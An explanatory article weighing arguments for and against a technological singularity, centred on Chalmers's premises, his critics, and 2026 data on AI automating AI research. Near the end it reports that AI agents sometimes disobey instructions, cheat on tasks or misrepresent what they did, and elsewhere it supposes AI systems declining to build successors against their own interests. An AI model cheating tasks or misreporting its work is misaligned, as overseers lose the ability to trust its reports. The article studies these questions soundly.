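# Arguments for and against a technological singularity

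## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines help build better machines, so that machine intelligence rises rapidly and far past the human level. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time people discussed it on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted this academic neglect in *The Singularity*. Academic interest has grown since. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, counts Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its defenders, along with a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers.

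The argument starts with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition when they quote the passage. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

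That date passed, but the argument does not depend on it. The passage leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before, and how long each would take to build. The word "unquestionably" obscures both questions, and much of the later dispute is about them.

In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technical progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later tied the word to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the 1993 paper, he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he considered were computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between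 people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Animals solve new problems at about the pace of natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that ran such trials much faster would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Past that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He also wrote that the forecast might fail if computer hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge's singularity, like Good's, therefore depends on machines taking over design.

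### Three ideas under one word

The word "singularity" had spread so widely that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted its uses into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the view that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The strong version holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. The event horizon is Vinge's idea that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as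 Deep Blue. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea that technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. In the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that smarter designers would not disrupt that trend, which contradicts Good. Evidence for one school is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. Chalmers took Good's idea as the core sense of "singularity", and the arguments for and against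 a technological singularity concern that idea.

### The improvement loop

Good's circle is now usually called recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. It can happen in a laboratory whose AI systems do the research for the next model, even if no single program rewrites itself.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, split the process into three loops according to what the AI improves.

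In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using trained models. These make the next system more capable on the same chips, and so better at finding further improvements. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although adjusting a finished model can take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI would improve the quality of chips by doing the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines for the factories. Better chips would let developers train stronger systems and run more copies of them, and those copies would then work on chip design. This loop is slower because factories must adopt the new technology and then mass-produce the chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as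 already exist would take roughly a year.

The chip production loop would increase the number of chips. Robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories, though building a new factory takes years. The extra chips would support better AI, which would design better robots.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. Software work is entirely digital, and the laboratories can record their own staff doing it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on knowledge that passes from master to apprentice. Production needs advanced robotics, which has progressed comparatively slowly. Earlier loops would keep running as later ones began, so there are three possible explosions: from software alone, from software and chip technology, and from all three loops. Davidson and colleagues put the rough odds that progress would keep accelerating after full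 automation at 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

These odds are judgements based on little data. The distinction between kinds of intelligence explosion matters more than the figures, because it shows which kinds a given objection applies to. If software research has steeply diminishing returns, a software-driven explosion fails, but one that also needs new chips or factories might still follow, more gradually and with more warning.

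### Three claims of rising strength

People who say they do or don't believe in a singularity may have quite different claims in mind, including the following three.

1. AI makes AI progress much faster for a time.
2. This faster progress leads soon to superintelligence.
3. Growth in AI capability follows a curve with a mathematical singularity, a point at which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time.

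In its full form, the first claim describes what researchers now call an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Progress does not have to keep accelerating for this to happen. As Davidson and colleagues note, replacing human researchers with AI could greatly increase the pace once, after which it could hold steady or fall back. A milder speed-up may already be under way. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had gained in one year what would previously have taken two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. Even if that estimate is right, a doubling would fall far short of an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

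The second claim is that this process leads to superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond that of the most capable human. Chalmers suggested that the gap should be at least as large as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Speed alone would not qualify, a point Vinge made by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The first and second claims together define a technological singularity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", but current events supported at most an early form of the first claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports the remark and notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

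To see what the third claim adds, compare four kinds of growth. Each column below starts at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 … | Hyperbolic: 5 ÷ (5 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

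Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, here 100%. In super-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising, here from 100% to 200% to 300%. The numbers in that column soon become enormous but stay finite in every year. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. In the last column, the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

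If x is the quantity and k is a positive constant, exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, so the percentage growth rate is constant. The hyperbolic column obeys dx/dt = kx², with k equal to one fifth, so its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x. Any fixed power of x above 1 would also make x infinite at a finite date, though a power only slightly above 1 puts that date far off. The hyperbolic column is easy to underrate because it doesn't catch up with the linear one until year 4.

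Chalmers gives an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and machines become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point speed would have passed every finite level. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this. Speed and intelligence might still climb until they approach physical limits, which could lie far above the human level.

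The term "explosive growth" can also be confusing. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model that counts growth as "explosive" once it is super-exponential, even if it never reaches infinity.

An objection to one claim may not affect the others. The finite supply of energy rules out claim three as a literal forecast but does not affect the first two. If automated research produced ten years of progress in one year and then ran out of accessible ideas, claim one would be true, but claim two could still be false. An objection that defeats claim one also defeats claim two, since claim two is about what the speed-up leads to, but superintelligence might still arrive slowly by other means. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes a further claim, that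 superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, which could be false even if machines far more intelligent than people existed.

### Why the question is live

On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about twenty others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Hinton and Bengio are pioneers of the methods behind current AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, and that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. They apply Good's argument to the AI research workforce. A few thousand people now do frontier AI research. Developers can copy AI systems and run them side by side, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these systems would then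 help build their successors.

The authors do not present this as certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they acknowledge: limited computing power, research tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

Others read the same developments differently. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see AI tools inside a human-run research process as about as momentous as the move from paper to spreadsheets. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that no intelligence explosion is imminent, according to the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

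Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In response, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily automate a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion. At many software firms, AI already writes nearly all the code, yet the firms still need people and ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which will determine the pace of progress.

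Chan and colleagues think that remaining work might also be automated. This is a crux, a disagreement whose resolution would change at least one side's conclusion. Narayanan's forecast would be wrong if AI systems came to run the whole research process and progress sped up sharply. If people were still needed in every cycle of research, the millions of copied researchers would spend much of their time waiting for them.

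## The basic argument and its premises

Chalmers turned Good's short passage into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is superintelligence. The premises are these:

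1. The equivalence premise: human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time limits are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, while "before too long" is the sum of the three periods. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Long periods make the premises easier to defend, but the conclusion weaker than the one now in dispute. If AI took forty years to go from just above the human level to superintelligence, the amplification premise would be true, but progress would be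 far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban could be one. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so if AI+ systems tried to design better successors and couldn't, the amplification premise would be false.

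Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments, one based on the prospect of emulating the human brain and the other on evolution having produced human intelligence without foresight. He gives one argument for each of the other two premises.

### From human-level AI to AI+

The argument for the extension premise relies on extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Chalmers argues that if human-level AI exists, an extendible method will have produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method, and extending it will produce AI+. The last two claims are true by definition, so only the first could be false.

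Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents who get better at it don't have cleverer children. Brain emulation, simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar weakness. Once the simulation behaves like the original brain, making it more exact won't make it more intelligent. Emulation might therefore produce human-level AI but nothing more intelligent. It could still help people find an extendible method, because they could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works.

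Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can improve almost any program. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh asks why anyone should expect this of machine learning. He points out that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a level on a task that further tweaking can't improve. But he also observes that the recent successes of deep learning had come largely from bigger networks and more data, and enlarging a network is one way to extend a method. Chalmers also wrote, in a 2012 reply to critics, that a small extension is enough to get from human-level AI to AI+, so the premise doesn't require unlimited improvement.

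An opponent could still argue that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that minds like ours can't easily be improved upon. Chalmers thinks both are possible but unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

### From AI+ to superintelligence

The amplification premise rests on an argument by mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. If the first domino falls, and each falling domino knocks over the next, they all fall.

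Call the human designers AI₀ and the first AI+ that they build AI₁. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, is one that its predecessor created and that exceeds its predecessor by at least δ. Chalmers then argues as follows:

1. If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists.
2. Whenever one system in the series exists, the next will exist too, absent defeaters.
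3. If the series never ends, it will eventually contain AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 depends on two definitions and one substantive claim. Each system is defined as more intelligent than its creator, and a defeater is defined so that a system facing none will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. The substantive claim is that a significantly more intelligent system can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its own creator could create.

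Suppose AI₁ is the best system that humans can build, and it is more intelligent than they are by δ. The best system that AI₁ can build should then exceed the best that humans can build, which is AI₁ itself, by at least δ. AI₁ can therefore build a more intelligent system, AI₂, and by the same reasoning AI₂ can build AI₃.

This reasoning assumes that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The argument for amplification depends almost entirely on it.

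Step 3 needs a small correction, because many equal increases in intelligence might not add up to superintelligence on every scale. Chalmers solves this by treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th system passes that mark, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. The proportionality thesis therefore only has to hold for one family of systems over several dozen generations.

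The induction shows that the series arrives, but not how soon. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Walsh objects to such appeals to speed with a version of Vinge's dog example, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to anyone who infers superintelligence from faster chips, but Chalmers doesn't, because his argument explicitly excludes speed from intelligence and the induction doesn't depend on it. Speed also helps a mind far more if it can already do the work. In 2012, Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

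Walsh also argues that human intelligence is just one point on a range that includes cockroaches and mice, so nobody should assume it is a tipping point. Defenders of the singularity often fail to say whether they mean the average person or the cleverest. In Chalmers's argument, however, the human level matters only because people are the first designers, and the first AI+ has to surpass its makers, whatever their level. Chalmers even allows that the process could start with a system less intelligent than people, if it could improve itself.

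Walsh's better point is that people may be intelligent enough to build AI+ without AI+ being intelligent enough to start a runaway process. The definition of AI+ does not rule this out. Only the proportionality thesis does, so that thesis needs its own evidence.

### Constant gains and shrinking gains

Chalmers notes that the thesis might fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table sets the human designers' intelligence at 100 and compares that series with one in which every gain is 10% and another in which the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10%.

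| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With constant gains, the 50th system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If a generation took three months, roughly the time it now takes to train a new leading model, reaching the 50th would take twelve and a half years. With halving gains, intelligence levels off at about 121.4. Walsh makes the same point with a series of halving gains that never takes a system beyond twice its starting intelligence. The limit depends on the size of the first gain.

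The last column has no ceiling, but reaching 100 times the human level would take about 60 billion billion generations. Gains that shrink fast enough would therefore put superintelligence out of reach in practice, so someone arguing against a singularity doesn't have to prove that intelligence has an upper limit.

All three columns assume that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. On a different scale, the same machines could produce a different pattern.

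The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against Chalmers that a series of ever smaller gains will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule this out, because each system in the series must exceed the one before by at least δ. That is correct but doesn't help much, because the definitions don't ensure that anyone will ever build a series that meets them. Chalmers accepts that critics can still question whether each system would be able to create the next.

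McDermott contributed to the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered in 2012. By Chalmers's count, about four commentaries presented a singularity as likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven examined the argument in detail. Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, since the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on it.

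Two other exchanges help clarify what the argument claims. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, so are the minds of mice, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of the class. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limits. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate, they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but not AI++.

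### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into three groups. One group is structural obstacles, which would mean that no important ability amplifies itself in the way the argument requires. This could happen because intelligence has a limit near the human level, because people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves, or because the gains shrink as in the table.

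A correlation obstacle would mean that machines can use some ability to keep increasing that same ability, but the abilities people care about don't increase with it. Machines might become ever better programmers without becoming better at science or at making peace. Chalmers considers this an open question but expects enough abilities to increase together for the result to matter. A machine might also create systems with abilities that it lacks. For example, skill at design probably doesn't make a designer happy, but a skilled designer might be able to create happy systems.

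A manifestation obstacle is a defeater that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have. Chalmers thinks these obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines don't want to take the next step or actively prevent it.

The structural obstacle that worries Chalmers most is diminishing returns. One danger is that designers who improve a system in small steps will get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that some route to improvement probably remains, and that designers can also jump to a very different design that looks promising. A limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would also produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. These replies make an early halt less likely,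 but they don't show that each gain will be as large as the last. Chalmers relies on an example to support that claim.

### The Turing example

Chalmers compares Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their ability to design things was relatively small, yet it meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". If small differences between designers lead to large differences between their designs, a 10% gain in intelligence might well produce a further gain of more than 10%.

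In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad disagrees about growth and has two objections to the Turing example.

One objection to this evidence is that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing. Nobody had made the easy discoveries or run short of resources by then, so a sceptic would also expect large returns. Thorstad doesn't deny that the proportionality thesis held at some point in the history of AI, only that it will continue to hold through a long process of self-improvement.

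Chalmers's best defence is that the process doesn't have to be very long, since superintelligence would still arrive if the thesis failed after the 49th gain of 10%. But one observation from the 1930s or 1940s is poor evidence even for 49 gains, particularly as all of them would come after machines had passed the human level. Thorstad's objection therefore removes most of the support for the thesis without showing that it is false. A critic who wants to show that it is false needs evidence that the gains would shrink, and Thorstad looks for this evidence in the rising difficulty of research, in bottlenecks and in physical limits.

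Thorstad and Chalmers also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers growth this fast and this prolonged an extraordinary claim, which deserves little credence until strong evidence supports it. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument and concludes only that people should take the possibility very seriously. Someone could consistently agree with both by thinking a singularity is unlikely but important enough to study.

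Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Thorstad writes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. The example therefore doesn't show that more intelligence makes a better designer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, since it works with any ability that can be used to produce more of itself. But then the example would have to show that a small difference in design ability between people led to a large difference in the design ability of their machines. Thorstad doubts that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

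The point about machines has weakened somewhat since 2024. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, including the 26% of research and development that Anthropic reported for August 2026, so machines with some design ability exist. But that figure measures how much of the work they do, while the proportionality thesis is about how much better each generation becomes at designing the next.

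### Is intelligence the same as skill at improving intelligence?

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that the idea rests on confusing being good at a task with being good at getting better at it. When he wrote, deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech and objects, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. People also learn a particular task much more easily than they learn how to learn, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

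The best reply is Good's own point that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A speech recogniser can't improve deep learning because nobody built it to do research, whereas developers now train AI systems to write code and run experiments. Walsh's examples from 2017 therefore don't apply to these systems, but the distinction behind them still does. An AI researcher that became 10% better at its job might find 10% more improvements, or it might need the extra skill just to keep finding the same number as the remaining ones became harder to find.

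A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that illustrates the same difficulty. Suppose we could train a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, the superteacher could produce still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it. Chalmers suggests two reasons why it fails. Ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because the brain's capacity is limited.

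A defender of the singularity can answer that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the learner as well as the lessons, for example by enlarging a network or replacing its architecture. This difference may well make the first few gains larger. Whether it also keeps later gains from shrinking depends on how quickly good ideas about AI become harder to find.

### Slowing down as a defeater

Even if every gain were large enough, people might decide not to continue. Chalmers thought it entirely possible that they would prevent the development of AI+ by legal, financial or military means, but doubted that they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might also refuse to build successors, because people had designed them to refuse or because they concluded that successors would be against their interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create better ones might restart the process, although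 AI+ systems built before it could restrain it.

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to ask for something like this. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

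In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced a first voluntary limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

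These measures would only delay the process, whereas a lasting stop would be a full defeater. A 14-day delay would lengthen a three-month cycle by at most about 15%, and probably by less, since older models could continue the research. Over 49 generations, this would add less than two years. A 90-day delay could double the length of the cycle, which would greatly help anyone trying to prepare, but the amplification premise would still be true. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and wants the companies to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) includes a similar demand from the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, and a call for laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

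Competition makes such a stop difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Chalmers heard the same reasoning years earlier from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. *Pacing the Frontier* accepts that each company and country is under this pressure, so it asks for an international effort.

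### Does "absent defeaters" make the argument empty?

If governments did stop automated AI research, Chalmers's conclusion would remain true, because it applies only when there are no defeaters. This condition irritated the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and attacked it in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define the three levels of AI, gave no reasons for the premises and left others to prove them wrong. He argued that adding "absent defeaters" to every line reduced the argument to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. Pigliucci also doubted that anyone could measure intelligence well enough to tell human-level AI from AI+.

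The published paper answers most of these objections, whatever happened in the talk. It defines the levels, supports each premise with an argument and limits defeaters to things that stop a system from using an ability it has. That limit keeps the argument from being empty, because shrinking gains would refute it, while a ban would only count as a defeater. The paper also includes a version that replaces intelligence with any ability that can be used to increase itself, though it doesn't explain how to measure such an ability in a machine.

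Pigliucci's complaint is strongest where the definition is vague. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. Suppose a million automated researchers had excellent ideas for a better AI system but too few chips to test them. The amplification premise is still true if the shortage is a defeater, but false if the shortage means that the researchers lack the ability to build the system. Chalmers thought the choice would not matter much for the philosophical argument, and it doesn't matter for a forecast because the better system doesn't get built either way.

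## Whether machines can take over AI research

A series of machines that each design a better one can't begin until some machine can do the designing. Chalmers covers this step with his equivalence premise, that human-level AI will exist before long. He gave two arguments for it, and neither relies on a particular method of building AI.

### The brain and evolution as evidence

The emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. Its other premises are that people will before long be able to emulate this machine, and that an emulation that behaves as a person does would be human-level AI. Biology supports the premise about the brain, since the body's other organs all seem to work this way. Physics supports the premise about emulation, because a computer with enough speed and memory can simulate physical processes very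 closely. The argument is weakest on timing, because an emulation needs a detailed scan of a human brain and a good account of how its cells behave, and nobody knows how much detail is enough.

The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can look ahead, borrow what works and drop failing designs, so they should be able to produce it much faster. A possible flaw is that we could only have observed a success. Even if intelligence required luck so rare that it arose on only one planet in a billion, the thinkers on that planet would find that evolution had produced them. Our existence is therefore poor evidence of how easy intelligence is to produce. The emulation argument avoids this problem because it requires only one working brain to copy.

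Some well-known critics argue that a computer could never match the human mind. According to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that can't be proved from those rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mind can't be such a set of rules. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can calculate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on experience and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write down as rules.

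John Searle's objection allows that a machine might behave exactly as people do. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook so good that the written replies look like a native speaker's. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Chalmers replies that the argument for a singularity depends only on how machines behave. If the machines in a laboratory design better machines without understanding anything, the better machines still exist. The argument doesn't depend on classical computation either. If Penrose were right about the physics of the brain, engineers could in principle build artificial devices that use the same physics.

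Dreyfus's objection is about behaviour, so this reply doesn't answer it. His objection was a good criticism of the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran largely on rules that programmers wrote. Current systems learn from examples and pick up much that nobody has written down. But the doubt about whether machines can acquire good judgement remains, and it is now the main sceptical argument about automated research.

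### A narrower premise

These arguments show at most that human-level AI is possible, and they give little reason to expect it this decade rather than next century. The present dispute doesn't depend on human-level AI, because Good's circle requires only a machine that can design better machines. The question has therefore narrowed to whether AI can do AI research.

A system that can't drive, cook or look after a child might still satisfy the narrower premise. But the average person couldn't do the work of a leading AI laboratory, so a machine that only equalled the average person might not be good enough.

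Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. The research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give an AI company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have better data on their own staff's work than on anyone else's. The narrower premise is also much easier to test than the old one, because these companies have begun to publish figures.

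### What the companies have measured

Much of this work now goes to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. The table gives four measures of their use. Chan and colleagues report the two from Anthropic. The OpenAI figures come from the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

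| What the company counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI: days of agent work for each day of human work in the research organisation | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
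| OpenAI: share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |

All four figures rose quickly, but they measure different things. Anthropic's 26% comes closest to measuring automation, but such a share can rise because AI takes over work people used to do, or because staff give it many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Not all of the other 74% is human work, since it includes work that AI did under closer supervision.

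OpenAI's September figures on task success rely on an AI classifier that judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

The 46% in the November report is an average of uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, the running of finished models. A laboratory could therefore hand over most of the checking to agents while its engineers still wrote most of the complex inference code.

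Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, which makes success rates hard to compare over time. If staff learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail, the rate rises even if the agents are no better. OpenAI instead observed its researchers delegating longer and higher-level work between January and August, which makes it more likely that the doubling from 23% to 46% reflects better agents.

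Reliability is still a problem. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### How long a task AI can finish

Company figures depend on what each company's staff are doing. METR instead gives every model a fixed set of tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

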